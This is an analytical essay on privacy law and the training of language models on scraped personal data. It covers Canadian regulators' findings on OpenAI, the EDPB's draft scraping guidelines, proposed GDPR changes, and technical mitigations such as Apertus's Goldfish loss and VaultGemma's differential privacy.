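A publicly accessible page is one that anyone can read without paying or logging in. The legal category of "publicly available" information, which a company can use without asking for consent, is much narrower. Regulations under the federal, Alberta and British Columbia privacy laws list what counts as publicly available. British Columbia's list includes directories, registries and publications but not social media. Alberta's list covers information in a publication only if it is reasonable to assume that the person it describes supplied it. Quebec's law doesn't treat information as public merely because it is on the web.

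The federal regulation lets a company collect, use or disclose personal information from public court and tribunal records without consent, but only where doing so relates directly to the purpose for which the information appears in the record.

The appeals court mentioned Nora's hospital stay in its opinion to explain why she kept custody of her son. Telling a landlord about the stay has nothing to do with that purpose, so under this rule a company would need her consent. Explaining custody law to a student is closer to the court's purpose, but a strict reading of "directly" might exclude that too.

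The rule resembles Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity in that whether a new use is lawful depends on where the information came from. But it covers purpose and not who receives the information, and it omits her comparison of old and new information flows, so a use with large public benefits could still be unlawful. The rule is much easier to apply than her theory, because a judge can work out why a fact is in a custody opinion without weighing fairness against free access to information.

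In *A.T. v. Globe24h.com* (2017), Canada's Federal Court applied the rule to a website that copied court decisions. The site, run from Romania, republished Canadian decisions, let search engines index them by name, and charged people for quick removal. The court held that the site's purpose wasn't directly related to the reason the personal information appeared in the decisions, even though anyone could read the same decisions for free on CanLII. A developer training a general chatbot has a more respectable purpose than Globe24h did, but it would still have to show a direct connection.

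The four regulators didn't analyze court records separately. OpenAI never claimed the exemption for scraped data, but the regulators considered it anyway and concluded that most of the data wouldn't qualify, partly because OpenAI's purpose in using it was unrelated to people's purpose in posting it. OpenAI later argued that the exemption might cover some licensed news. In Quebec it also relied on an exception for journalistic, historical and genealogical material that serves to inform the public. Quebec's regulator agreed that some news text could qualify but refused to extend the exception to training in general. It didn't discuss obituaries, which might count as genealogical material.

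### How well the new filter works

OpenAI told the regulators that it now masks details that identify private people, such as names, social media handles, home addresses and phone numbers, before training on web pages, licensed text and chats. It said the filter uses context to distinguish private people from public figures and fictional characters. For a public figure, the filter would mask a home address but keep a business address.

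This could help Nora much more than a pattern filter would. OpenAI's filter would leave in the paragraph about her hospital stay, but if it masked her name throughout the opinion, the model couldn't directly connect the stay to her. The filter could also keep Woody Guthrie's name while masking Gerald Amsel's, if it can tell which of them the public has a reason to know about.

OpenAI reported that the filter found 98–99% of the personal details in a public benchmark of about 300,000 synthetic texts, with a false-positive rate of 3–6%. OpenAI had first fine-tuned the filter on a small part of the same benchmark, so these results probably overstate its performance. OpenAI also tested the filter on 80,000 synthetic chat excerpts labeled by people and found that its decisions largely matched the labels. It also reported that the filter detected 25% more identifiers than the outside tool it replaced,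 with over 96% fewer false positives.

None of these tests used court opinions or obituaries, and the published figures don't show how often the filter mistakes a private person for a public one. As with the Swiss rulings, even catching 98–99% of mentions may not be enough for a long document. If a document mentions Nora 40 times and the filter's misses are independent, there is a 33–55% chance that at least one mention stays unmasked.

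The regulators relied on OpenAI's results without testing the filter. The Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada's *Backgrounder* presents the filter and its benefits as established fact. The Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner of Alberta's *Investigation by Canadian privacy authorities into OpenAI results in joint report* (2026) is more careful, and presents these claims as what OpenAI "has indicated".

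OpenAI also trains its models to refuse requests for private or sensitive information, even when the information is on the open web. It reported that GPT-3.5 blocked such information 98% of the time and GPT-4 100% of the time, but gave the regulators no evidence to support these figures. The categories it measured were narrower than the legal definition of personal information. For instance, it had no figures on how often the models repeated rumors.

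### Accuracy

OpenAI's tests had found GPT-4 to be 70–80% accurate on subjects such as history and science, and GPT-3.5 about 19 percentage points worse. OpenAI had never measured how accurate either model was about people in general. It had run evaluations in that area only in response to false criminal accusations, the kind of error Arve Hjalmar Holmen complained about.

OpenAI argued that personal information in ChatGPT's answers most likely appears in many places on the web. The regulators replied that being widely published doesn't make information true. The 200 stories about Brandl's arrest illustrate their point.

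Federal law requires information to be as accurate as its purpose demands. The regulators contrasted a wedding speech, where a mistake matters little, with the assessment of a housing application, where it could do serious harm. They concluded that users couldn't tell whether an answer was accurate enough, because the warning was in small gray type at the bottom of the screen and GPT-3.5 didn't cite sources. In one of their tests, ChatGPT wrongly named an academic as part of a research project and repeated the error when asked to confirm it.

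Newer models seem to be more accurate, at least about well-known people. In an OpenAI test of questions about individuals, which excluded GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, models without web search averaged 41% accuracy. On biographies of notable people, OpenAI reported that GPT-5's reasoning version had a hallucination rate of 3.7% without search and 1.0% with it. The tests are too different to measure the improvement, and results for notable people are a poor guide to how a model would describe Brandl.

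British Columbia's law mainly requires information to be accurate when it is likely to affect a decision about someone or be sent to another organization. Its regulator found a violation wherever ChatGPT's output had been used in one of these ways, which could include a tenant losing an apartment because of an error. Quebec's rule also applies only when a decision is involved, and its regulator found no evidence that ChatGPT had made any decisions about the people concerned.

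### Access, correction and deletion

Canadians can ask a company what personal information it holds about them and have errors corrected. OpenAI searches its training data for someone only if it can tie the information to that person alone, usually through an email address or phone number. Otherwise it discloses only whether the person's name appears in the data.

For court records, this requirement can work against the people it is meant to protect. The opinion about Nora contains her name and medical history but not her email address or phone number. OpenAI would have little to match her details against, so she might learn only that someone called Nora Veldt is in the data.

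If OpenAI confirms that an answer is wrong, it may fine-tune the model to correct it. If that doesn't work, it can put the person's name or other details on a blocklist, which stops ChatGPT from displaying those details or responding to questions about them. It handles deletion requests similarly, by blocking the details in answers and filtering them out of future training. OpenAI said removing one person's information from an existing model isn't feasible. For public figures, whom OpenAI generally identifies by whether they have a Wikipedia page, it can now block a single detail and leave the rest.

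A newer measure makes ChatGPT more likely to search the web when someone asks about a person who has requested a correction. The federal regulator accepted this, together with the blocklist, as an adequate way to correct answers. It would work well for Holmen, because a search would find no record of a murder, but it could harm Brandl after an expungement, when a search would find only the arrest. The regulators had noticed that GPT-4 revealed more personal information than GPT-3.5 when it could search.

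### What OpenAI promised

The regulators held OpenAI accountable for releasing ChatGPT before it had measured the accuracy of personal information or adopted a policy for deleting its training data. They cited a cofounder's statement, made before the investigation, that factuality was the company's "biggest concern" at the launch. OpenAI disputed most of the findings, but it had retired GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 by April 2025 and said it had applied the new safeguards when training their successors.

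It also made further promises, with deadlines of up to six months:

- to explain its training sources in plainer language, including in a blog post promoted in Canada
- to warn people without an account, before their first message, that it may train on their chats
- to make exported account data easier to read
- to keep retired training data out of model development, under strict access controls
- to test a safeguard against revealing the names and birth dates of public figures' young relatives
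- to report to the regulators every quarter until it had kept these promises

The regulators had also recommended that OpenAI stop collecting from sources with a lot of personal information, such as social media and forums, and train future models only on personal information for which it had valid consent. OpenAI did not promise to do either. It still collects the unfiltered text and masks it afterward, and it may keep the raw copy even after a website has deleted the page. A court file that is later sealed could therefore remain in its archive.

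### Four laws, different outcomes

A "conditionally resolved" complaint is one where the regulator found a violation but accepts the company's measures and promises as a remedy.

| Regulator | Consent for scraped data | Rest of the complaint |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Canada (federal) | Conditionally resolved | Conditionally resolved |
| British Columbia | Unresolved | Complaint unresolved as a whole |
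| Alberta | Unresolved | Complaint unresolved as a whole |
| Quebec | Unresolved | Data retention unresolved; purposes, individual rights and accountability conditionally resolved; no finding on openness or accuracy |

The federal regulator decided that OpenAI may now rely on implied consent for future models. It reasoned that the filter greatly reduces the risk and that more people now know how developers train chatbots. It acknowledged that the data would still include some old posts and posts by third parties, but expected these to be a small part of it.

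British Columbia and Alberta couldn't adopt this reasoning because their laws contain no "implied consent", as Scassa points out in *Some Quick Thoughts on the Privacy Commissioners' Joint Report of Findings*. British Columbia's law instead deems people to have consented if they voluntarily gave the company their information for an obvious purpose. The company can also notify people and give them a reasonable chance to refuse. Alberta's rules are similar. OpenAI had met neither condition for the people in its scraped data, and better filtering doesn't change that.

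Quebec's regulator faulted OpenAI for failing to document whether people had been properly informed or had consented. It advised OpenAI not to collect information when in doubt, and to check that a parent had agreed to the publication of details about a child under 14. It also found that Quebec law required training on users' ChatGPT conversations to be off by default.

### Is consent impossible?

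OpenAI's main objection was that a strict consent rule would effectively prohibit training on the open web, because a model needs a huge amount of text and OpenAI can't identify and contact everyone mentioned in trillions of words. British Columbia and Alberta agreed with the factual part of this argument and concluded that OpenAI "has not obtained, and cannot obtain, consent" under their laws for the scraped data.

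The regulators didn't accept this as a defense. They replied that they have to apply the laws as written and that only legislators can change them. They also cited a 2024 Federal Court of Appeal decision against Facebook, which held that a company can't escape its duties by choosing a business model that makes them impossible to meet.

This is a good answer to the claim that the law shouldn't apply, but it doesn't show that the law is sensible. If nobody can meet the consent requirement, it gives developers no reason to filter a corpus carefully, because the corpus is unlawful either way. In practice, the two provinces left the complaint unresolved and joined in monitoring whether OpenAI keeps its promises, without ordering it to stop.

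The federal approach rewards better filtering, but it stretches the meaning of consent. Nora doesn't consent just because other people have learned how chatbots work. In effect, the federal regulator weighed the benefits of training against the remaining risk to people like her. That is a reasonable way to decide, but calling it her consent hides that nobody asked her. A more direct argument would be that masked text no longer identifies her. That argument would cover the training but not the collection, since OpenAI has to copy her name before it can mask it.

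Several court cases could change these rules. When the regulators published their findings, the Supreme Court of Canada had heard Facebook's appeal but hadn't yet ruled. Clearview AI was asking the same court to hear its case from British Columbia. In Alberta, an appeal was pending after a judge struck out the words linking "publication" to magazines, books and newspapers in the province's exemption for publicly available information. The regulators expected these cases to affect how much information counts as publicly available, but not to change their conclusion that much of OpenAI's training data falls outside that category.

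The federal commissioner called for updated privacy laws in *Statement by the Privacy Commissioner of Canada regarding a joint investigation* (Dufresne, 2026). Alberta's commissioner, Diane McLeod, wants legislators to let AI companies keep developing the technology, but only in ways that protect privacy. For scraped data, legislators would probably need to provide a legal ground that doesn't depend on pretending people have agreed. The GDPR already has one, called legitimate interest.

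## The European rules on scraping for AI training

Legitimate interest lets a company process personal data without consent if it needs the data for a lawful aim and the interests of the people concerned don't outweigh its own. The big AI companies have generally relied on it for training, according to Fortune's *Europe's privacy watchdogs tell AI companies what they must do* (2024). In July 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), where the EU's national privacy regulators agree on how to interpret the GDPR, published draft guidelines on how this applies to developers who scrape the web. *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) would allow a good deal of scraping. But the draft is hard to apply to records that one person publishes about another, and it barely covers arrests and convictions.

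The EDPB took comments until October 30 and doesn't appear to have published a final version of the guidelines. IAPP's *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), an article for privacy professionals, calls major changes unlikely. Such guidelines aren't law, but national regulators generally enforce them as the European baseline, as the scraping company Zyte notes in *Why Europe’s new AI scraping guidelines miss the mark* (2026).

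### The three-part test

The EDPB almost entirely rules out consent as a legal basis, because a developer who scrapes the web has no contact with most of the people in the data. OpenAI could not comply with the law in British Columbia and Alberta for the same reason. Under the GDPR, a developer can instead rely on legitimate interest if it meets three conditions.

The developer must have a legitimate interest, meaning one that is lawful, clearly stated and real. This requirement is easy to meet. The EDPB lists building a chatbot as a possible example, and a developer that hasn't decided how its model will be used can describe its general aim, such as whether it is commercial or scientific.

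The developer must also need the personal data, so it can't rely on legitimate interest if a less intrusive method would work equally well. The EDPB suggests scraping selected sources instead of a large part of the web, or using synthetic or pseudonymized data. This could be a demanding condition, but outsiders can hardly check it, because they would have to train a model on a narrower corpus to show that it would be equally good. Models trained on the Common Pile, a corpus narrowed for copyright reasons, did well, but that corpus included millions of court cases, so the result doesn't show how a model would do without them.

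Finally, the interests of the people in the data must not outweigh the developer's. The EDPB gives more weight to sensitive data and to data about children, and points out that developers can't easily delete anything from a trained model. It also considers people's interest in speaking freely, since they may censor themselves if a model with web search could identify them from an anonymous post. The experiments on Hacker News and Reddit users suggest that this risk is realistic.

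A developer that fails the balancing test can add safeguards, such as replacing names with placeholders, removing duplicates or letting people object before it collects anything. Steps the GDPR already requires aren't supposed to count. But the EDPB lists the exclusion of intrusive websites both as data minimization, which the GDPR requires, and as an extra safeguard, so a developer can't tell whether leaving out health forums would count in its favor.

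This part of the draft is unlikely to change much. In November, the EDPB kept the same three conditions in the final version of its general guidance on legitimate interest, *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026).

### What people can reasonably expect

The balance depends partly on whether people could reasonably expect their data to be used this way. As a rule of thumb, the EDPB considers people more likely to expect others to process their data if they made it visible to everyone themselves. In one of its examples, an open platform tells its users that it permits scraping, so they can expect developers to train on their posts. In another, the platform blocks crawlers and forbids AI training, so its users can't be expected to foresee that developers will train on their posts.

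This works well enough for a blogger, but suppose the Veldts lived in the EU. Ruth might expect a crawler to copy Gerald Amsel's obituary, since she published it. Nora published nothing, and the funeral home's crawler settings aren't evidence of what she expected.

The EDPB's one example of a text-model developer that would generally pass the balancing test has the same limitation. This developer uses only freely accessible material that the people concerned have "manifestly made" public. It also respects copyright holders' objections, limits memorization and discloses its sources. Hardly any court filing, arrest report or obituary would count as manifestly made public by the person concerned. The EDPB doesn't say whether a developer that scraped these records but took every other precaution would pass.

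### A court website, a register and a health forum

Marek Dolny, the invented applicant to the European Court of Human Rights, appears in a judgment that mentions his tuberculosis and a prison hospital. The court's website is official and open to everyone, and Dolny could expect his name to appear there because the court names most applicants. He had much less reason to expect developers to train a chatbot on the judgment. The EDPB suggests excluding websites from scraping if their subject matter makes them particularly intrusive, and a collection of judgments about prison, torture and illness might well qualify.

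Excluding the site would remove much of European human rights law from a model's training data. Replacing applicants' names with placeholders would be better, because the model could then learn the law but not whose illness led to the case. With that safeguard, the balance should favor the developer, as long as its software rarely misses a name. The judgment would still be online under Dolny's name, so a chatbot with web search could find it.

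The EDPB's advice on public registers is inconsistent. To keep data accurate, it recommends scraping official, well-maintained sources such as government registries. But some government registries let anyone look up a person's name, address and contact details, and the EDPB suggests excluding data from such registers because people may not be aware of this access.

The two recommendations are compatible if the advice on accuracy covers only data that the developer has a good reason to collect. A chatbot has more use for the name of a company's director than for her home address. But a company register may print both in one entry, and the EDPB doesn't explain which recommendation should take priority. Awareness is also a poor test, since a director may know that the register shows her address but have had no choice about it. An official source also doesn't keep a model accurate after she moves.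 The EDPB recommends recording when the developer scraped each page, but a date in the developer's files won't help a user see that the address is old.

A forum for bereaved parents, like the one where Nora posts as "greyheron", should be the easiest case, although the rule of thumb suggests the wrong answer. The members post about themselves on an open website, which the EDPB treats as a sign that they expect reuse. But they write about their health, they rely on pseudonyms, and some have former partners who would like to find them. The EDPB suggests excluding publications that could expose people to abuse, prejudice or physical harm, so a developer following this advice would leave the forum out.

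General discussion sites are more difficult, because posts about illness are scattered among posts about everything else. In one EDPB example, a developer collects up to 20 years of social media and forum posts without direct identifiers, and the EDPB accepts that the developer needn't notify each writer. The example concerns only the duty to inform people, but in it the EDPB treats missing names as a meaningful protection. Lermen and colleagues removed names and links from Hacker News users' posts, and their agent still identified two-thirds of the writers.

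### Special category data collected by accident

Passing the balancing test isn't enough for Dolny's tuberculosis. Article 9 forbids processing special category data unless an exception applies, and anyone who crawls millions of pages will collect some by accident. The EDPB therefore borrows from *GC and Others*, in which the EU's Court of Justice limited a search engine's duties to its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". It considers that similar reasoning may protect a developer if:

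1. its processing resembles a search engine's in relevant ways;
2. it collects special category data only incidentally, despite trying not to;
3. it can't readily tell in advance whether a source contains such data, or how much, and so can't prevent its collection;
4. it takes the measures within its power to stop such data from spreading.

Those measures apply from data collection through the model's release and use. The developer must apply filters before it collects data, and delete special category data as soon as it finds any or someone plausibly reports it. It must test whether outsiders can extract such data from the model, filter the model's answers, and keep monitoring them after release. This is stricter than the rule in *GC and Others*, under which Google's duties began only when someone complained.

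A company register would often qualify, because nobody would expect it to mention a director's illness. A health forum can't, because anyone who scrapes it knows what it contains. For the same reason, human rights judgments probably can't qualify while they still name the applicants. The conditions would matter most for sources such as local news sites, where most pages are harmless but a few describe someone's breakdown.

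The comparison with a search engine is the most doubtful part. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), written by lawyers at Squire Patton Boggs, argues that the Court could be flexible because a search engine can always undo the harm to one person by removing a link, and that a trained model has no equivalent. The duty to filter in advance, which the Court didn't impose on search engines, partly makes up for this, but it doesn't help people whose details get through. The EDPB also doesn't specify which similarities to a search engine are relevant.

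### The gap for arrests and convictions

Article 10 sets a separate rule for criminal-offense data. A private company may process it only under the control of an official authority, or where EU or national law authorizes the processing and provides safeguards. The Court of Justice dealt with criminal-offense data and special categories together in *GC and Others*, and the EDPB mentions Article 10 when it summarizes the judgment. But the EDPB's four conditions and the duties to filter and delete refer only to special categories. A developer that found Dolny's record would have to delete the mention of tuberculosis, but the draft contains no instructions for the mention of prison.

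Developers could apply the four conditions to criminal-offense data by analogy, since the Court treated the two alike. A stricter regulator could conclude that the conditions don't cover such data, which would make scraping almost any newspaper archive unlawful unless a specific law allowed it. The analogy seems more sensible, because otherwise a shoplifting conviction would have more protection than a psychiatric history, but a developer can't safely assume that its regulator will accept it.

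The uncertainty could hurt someone in the EU with a case like Owen Brandl's. The EDPB's advice on accuracy favors the court's docket, which shows the dismissal, over 200 copies of a news story. But the docket entry is criminal-offense data too, so a cautious developer might exclude the only record that clears him and still fail to filter out some of the stories about the accusation.

### Too weak or unworkable?

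EPIC, an American privacy group, told the EDPB in October that scraping for AI training is almost never legal and that the draft guidelines should state this more firmly. It also objected that the draft doesn't cover companies that scrape data to sell but don't plan to train a model. A developer who buys such a dataset is still responsible for how it uses the data. But the developer can't exclude sources before collection, which is the most useful step in the draft, because the seller has already collected the data.

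The gap may extend beyond data brokers, the example EPIC gives. Common Crawl also collects pages for others to use. If the exclusion covers it too, the guidelines don't address the collection of some of the most widely used training data.

Practitioners have nearly the opposite complaint. Privacy World points out that the EDPB admits a developer may not know what an untargeted crawl has collected, yet requires the developer to filter the data by category as if it knew. Privacy World also expects the public notice that replaces individual letters to go unread. It objects that the EDPB's example of a lawful developer depends on respecting copyright, which privacy regulators have neither the authority nor the evidence to judge. In its view, developers would have to prove that they were diligent rather than that they had reduced the harm.

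The argument about knowledge is only partly convincing. A developer can tell that a forum is for people with cancer without reading the posts, and can exclude the whole site. The argument is much stronger for a single sentence about someone's illness in a local news story. The point about diligence is also fair, because a well-documented filter that missed Dolny's name would satisfy an auditor without helping Dolny.

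### Does a trained model contain personal data?

Regulators have disagreed about whether a model can contain personal data after training. In July 2024 Hamburg's data protection commissioner published a discussion paper arguing that language models don't store personal data, because their weights reflect general patterns rather than separate records about individuals. If that is right, people can demand access to, correction of or deletion of personal data in a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. A company could also lawfully use a model that somebody else had trained unlawfully.

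The EDPB rejected this as a general rule in Opinion 28/2024, adopted that December. Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is anonymous only if there is an insignificant chance of extracting people's data from it or getting the data through ordinary questions. Regulators must consider every method someone is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data, and decide case by case. Euronews (2024) quoted the digital-rights advocate Itxaso Domínguez de Olazábal, who warned that so much discretion could lead to inconsistent enforcement.

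The extraction experiments support the EDPB's view. Claude reproduced nearly all of a *Harry Potter* novel even though its weights held no separate record of the book, so what someone can extract from a model can't be judged only from how it stores text. But the Hamburg view may often be right in practice for a person who appears in just one document. In the Hubble experiments, biographies that appeared only once left barely any detectable trace.

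Applying the EDPB's test to a whole model hides this difference. Any chatbot that can describe a living politician without searching contains some personal data, so it is hard to see how a general-purpose chatbot could count as anonymous. But Dolny could not learn from that finding whether the model had retained information about his illness. Testing the model for each person would fit the evidence better, although a developer could do this only for people who asked.

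The International Center for Law and Economics, an American think tank, argues for regulating outputs instead. This is appealing because a landlord, for example, acts on what a chatbot writes, not on the model's weights. Regulating outputs also covers crimes the chatbot makes up and details it finds through web search, neither of which depends on whether the model stores someone's data.

Output filtering is a weaker approach for open-weight models. Once a developer has published the weights, anyone can run the model without the filter and try to extract what it was hiding. Privacy World makes a related objection to the EDPB's reliance on filters, which stop personal data from showing but leave it in the model. A good filter may prevent most of the harm when companies keep models on their own servers, but excluding data from the training corpus matters more for published models.

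### The Cologne and Rome rulings

Courts have said little about this so far. In May 2025 the Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused a German consumer group's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on adults' public Facebook and Instagram posts. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest, partly because users knew about the plan and could object. Relying on *GC and Others*, it also held that when a post contains sensitive details about someone other than the user, the Article 9 ban takes effect only once that person asks Meta to remove the details.

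The court's decision is more lenient than the EDPB's draft, which requires filters before anyone asks. But it was a preliminary assessment, and Meta was in a better position than an ordinary scraper because it runs the platforms and could notify users directly and offer them an objection form. Nobody could do that for the people named in a scraped archive of judgments. The court's solution for third parties also works only if they know that somebody has written about them.

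Italy's privacy regulator fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, partly for training ChatGPT without first establishing an adequate legal basis. A court in Rome annulled the fine in 2026 solely on jurisdictional grounds, without deciding whether the training was lawful. Under the GDPR, the regulator in the country where a company has its main EU office usually leads cross-border cases, and OpenAI's main EU office is in Ireland. Jurisdiction is also at issue in Arve Hjalmar Holmen's complaint, which the Irish regulator took over from Norway.

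Ireland's Data Protection Commission (DPC) therefore has more influence over scraping than any other national authority. It has recently concentrated on private data. Its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026), published on December 4, announced that several companies had dropped plans to train on private messages that their AI agents could read. The DPC considers such training a breach of the GDPR. It also warned that companies may train on special category data only in full compliance with the GDPR, but didn't explain what that requires for public web pages.

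### Proposed changes to the GDPR

Legislators may settle some of these questions before the courts do. The European Commission's proposed Digital Omnibus would amend the GDPR. A new Article 88c would confirm that developers can rely on legitimate interest to build and run AI, and a new exception in Article 9 would cover special category data that ends up in training data incidentally. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), published on Truth on the Market, the International Center for Law and Economics' blog, supported both changes.

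Member states at first resisted Article 88c. A compromise text of April 15 explicitly opposed it, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. On October 21, they agreed on a negotiating position that revives the article as Article 88bis (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

Commentators disagree about how much Article 88bis would change. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), calls it "digital expropriation" and argues that it would automatically treat AI companies' interests as outweighing everyone else's. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, expects a smaller change, since developers already rely on legitimate interest and would still have to weigh their interests against people's under the existing legal ground and conditions that the article refers to. That seems the better reading of the text as Cornelißen describes it.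 But noyb's concern has some basis, because a developer would certainly cite the new article as a sign that the balance should go its way.

For special category data, the governments' position resembles the EDPB's draft. Such data may remain in a training set only incidentally, and a company that finds any must delete it. If deletion isn't technically possible, the company must keep the data out of its model's answers and away from third parties. Neither text would allow a developer to scrape a health forum for its posts about illness.

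The governments also want to treat pseudonymized data as not personal for a recipient who can't identify the people in it. This could make anonymized court judgments much easier to use for training. It would also give developers a reason to argue that they can't identify anyone, while search agents are getting better at identifying people.

None of this is law yet. The European Parliament had no position when Rijo (2026) reported on the agreement in *EU Council agrees 4-month cookie re-ask wait for Digital Omnibus talks*. In *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, Rudl (2026) expects one in February 2027. Parliament and the governments can negotiate a final text only after that. Cornelißen describes an exception for special categories of data but none for criminal-offense data, so even a quick agreement might leave developers unsure how to treat arrest reports.

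## Filtering and training methods: Apertus and VaultGemma

The EDPB wants developers to limit what their models memorize but leaves the method to them. The Swiss team behind Apertus, released in September 2025, filtered its corpus and changed the training objective so that the model wouldn't memorize passages verbatim. Google trained VaultGemma, released the same month, with differential privacy. Both methods seem to work well on a text that appears once but do much less for someone like Owen Brandl, whose arrest appears in many slightly different versions.

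### How Apertus filters its sources

Researchers at EPFL, ETH Zurich and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, along with the code to rebuild its training corpus of 15 trillion tokens. Most of the text comes from filtered versions of Common Crawl. Anyone can download the weights and train the models to stop refusing requests, so the team addressed privacy before and during pretraining.

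Website owners use a file called robots.txt to list the crawlers they want to keep out. A crawler normally checks the file when it visits, so a newspaper that blocked AI crawlers in 2024 can't take back the pages they copied in 2015. The *Apertus* technical report describes how the team applied such blocks retroactively. The team checked the January 2025 robots.txt files of the million English and million non-English websites that contributed the most text. If a site blocked even one AI crawler on the team's list, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, the team deleted everything from that site, going back to 2013. This removed about 8% of the English tokens and 4% of the non-English tokens.

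The rule solves a problem that the Canadian regulators had noticed, since nobody could block GPTBot by name until OpenAI had collected most of its data. But it gives the choice to the website's owner, so if a case-law site allows crawlers, the opinion about Nora Veldt stays in the corpus even if she wants it removed. The team also treated a missing file as permission, so old pages from a site that has since shut down can stay in. So, it seems, can pages from sites outside the top million, which probably include many small newspapers and funeral homes.

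The team also dropped the most toxic 5% of documents in each of nine languages. Its pattern filter catches items such as email addresses but not names. The team switched the filter off for math and code because of false alarms.

The team also collected 9.1 billion tokens of Swiss court decisions. It published about half of them as a dataset but left it out of pretraining. Its stated reason was to keep the process "as neutral as possible", not to protect the parties. The team suggests that others could use the decisions to customize the model. Copies of the same decisions on ordinary websites may still have entered the training data through the crawl.

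### The Goldfish loss

Ordinary pretraining scores the model on every token. Hans, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Be like a Goldfish, Don't Memorize! Mitigating Memorization in Generative LLMs*, proposed leaving some tokens out of the score. The model still reads an omitted token as context for later ones, but training never rewards it for predicting that token. If the model later tries to recite the passage, it has to guess at that point, and a wrong guess can throw off everything after it. In symbols, training lowers

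−(1/|G|) Σ Gᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁),

where Gᵢ is 0 for an omitted token and 1 for any other, and |G| is the number of tokens that count. Apertus omits about 2% of tokens.

The program computes a hash, a number derived from the preceding 50 tokens, and uses it to decide whether to omit the next one, so it omits the same tokens from identical passages every time. Choosing tokens at random would fail on repeated text, because a token omitted from one copy would almost certainly count in the next.

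To test this, the team planted passages from old books in the corpus, between 1 and 128 times each. It then gave the models the start of a passage and compared their next 500 tokens with the original using Rouge-L, which measures how much of the original appears in the output in the same order. When it always chose the most likely next token, the 70-billion-parameter model scored 0.188 on passages it was trained on 128 times and 0.178 on passages it was never trained on.

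Some of that success may come from the size of the corpus. A text repeated 128 times in 15 trillion tokens is a smaller share of the data than a single copy in the smaller Hubble corpus, from which models learned little. The team's smaller experiments are better evidence that the Goldfish loss reduces memorization. The team trained models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on 83 billion tokens, with and without the Goldfish loss, and the models trained with it recited far less. The largest of these still memorized slightly more as repetition increased.

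The method failed on famous texts. Of 10,672 planted passages, the model reproduced 22 largely intact, all from works such as the Bible, Shakespeare's plays and the US Constitution. The web has many versions of these, with different line breaks. A single different token changes the hash, so the method drops different tokens from each version, and the model can learn from one version the tokens dropped from another.

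News stories have the same weakness. The sentence about Brandl's arrest is roughly 30 tokens long, so the 50 tokens before any word in it include whatever headline or menu appears above it on each of the 200 websites. Training would therefore skip different words in different copies, and the model would still be trained on any given word in about 196 of the 200.

The Goldfish loss also does little to stop a model from learning short facts, even from a text that appears once. If omissions are independent, about 36% of 50-token passages lose no tokens (0.98⁵⁰). The word "depression" in the sentence about Nora's hospital stay has about a 2% chance of being omitted. A test that compares 500 tokens can't show whether a model has learned that word. The team also planted synthetic personal information, which would be a closer match to court records, but reported memorization results only for the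 books.

The Goldfish loss did little or no harm to the models' abilities. At 8 billion parameters, the model trained with it did slightly better than the one trained without it on nearly every benchmark, scoring 66.6% against 65.7% on HellaSwag, a test of choosing how a passage continues. At 1 billion, it did slightly worse on several. Differences this small are probably noise. The effect of the source filters on ability is harder to judge. The chat version of Apertus 70B scored 69.6% on MMLU, a broad knowledge test, compared with 87.5% for Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, but the two models differ in much more than their privacy measures.

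### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy protects every record in a corpus, whether or not anyone has recognized it as sensitive. Formally, let M be a training procedure that involves some randomness, and let D and D′ be two training sets that differ in one record. M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set S of possible trained models,

P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

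The term δ allows for rare failures of the e^ε limit. If ε and δ are both small, someone who examines the finished model can hardly tell whether the record was in the training data.

Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in the technical report *VaultGemma*, describe a model with 1 billion parameters, which Google trained this way from the start on the same mixture of text as its Gemma 2 27B model. Each training step works as follows:

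1. The program draws a random batch of about 518,000 sequences, each 1,024 tokens long.
2. For each sequence separately, it computes the change in the weights that would make that sequence more probable.
3. It shrinks any change that exceeds a fixed size.
4. It adds up the changes, adds random noise and updates the weights.

The fixed size limits how much the one sequence that mentions Nora's hospital stay can change the weights, and the noise hides most of that change. The model still learns grammar because hundreds of thousands of sequences push the weights in the same direction. After 100,000 steps, VaultGemma's privacy guarantee is ε ≤ 2.0 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ (about one in nine billion).

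Those numbers describe the protection for one sequence, not for one person or document. Google split long documents across sequences and packed short ones together. It also sampled some documents up to seven times, though for most sources the figure was below three. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

### The mathematics of repetition

As Brown and colleagues warned, the guarantee weakens when a fact is repeated. If the fact appears in k sequences, the factor becomes e^(kε). Suppose a model trained without any text about Brandl would have a one-in-a-million chance of answering a certain question with the accusation against him. With ε = 2, the guarantee limits the chance for a model trained with such text as follows.

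| Sequences with the accusation | Factor | Highest chance the guarantee allows |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 7.4 | 1 in 135,000 |
| 2 | 55 | 1 in 18,000 |
| 3 | 403 | 1 in 2,500 |
| 5 | 22,026 | 1 in 45 |
| 7 | 1.2 million | No limit |

The δ term grows too, to δ(1 + e^ε + … + e^((k−1)ε)). At 13 sequences it exceeds 1, and the standard formula no longer limits the probability of any outcome, whatever its starting chance. A tighter analysis of the training procedure might extend the guarantee to somewhat more sequences, but 200 news stories are far beyond 13.

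The docket entry that records Brandl's dismissal appears in one sequence, or a few if Google sampled it repeatedly. Differential privacy therefore all but ensures that the model won't learn that the prosecutor dropped the case, but it gives no such guarantee for the arrest. In Google's announcement of the model, also titled *VaultGemma*, Sinha and McKenna (2025) explain that the model has essentially not learned a fact that appears in a single sequence but can generally provide one that appears in many.

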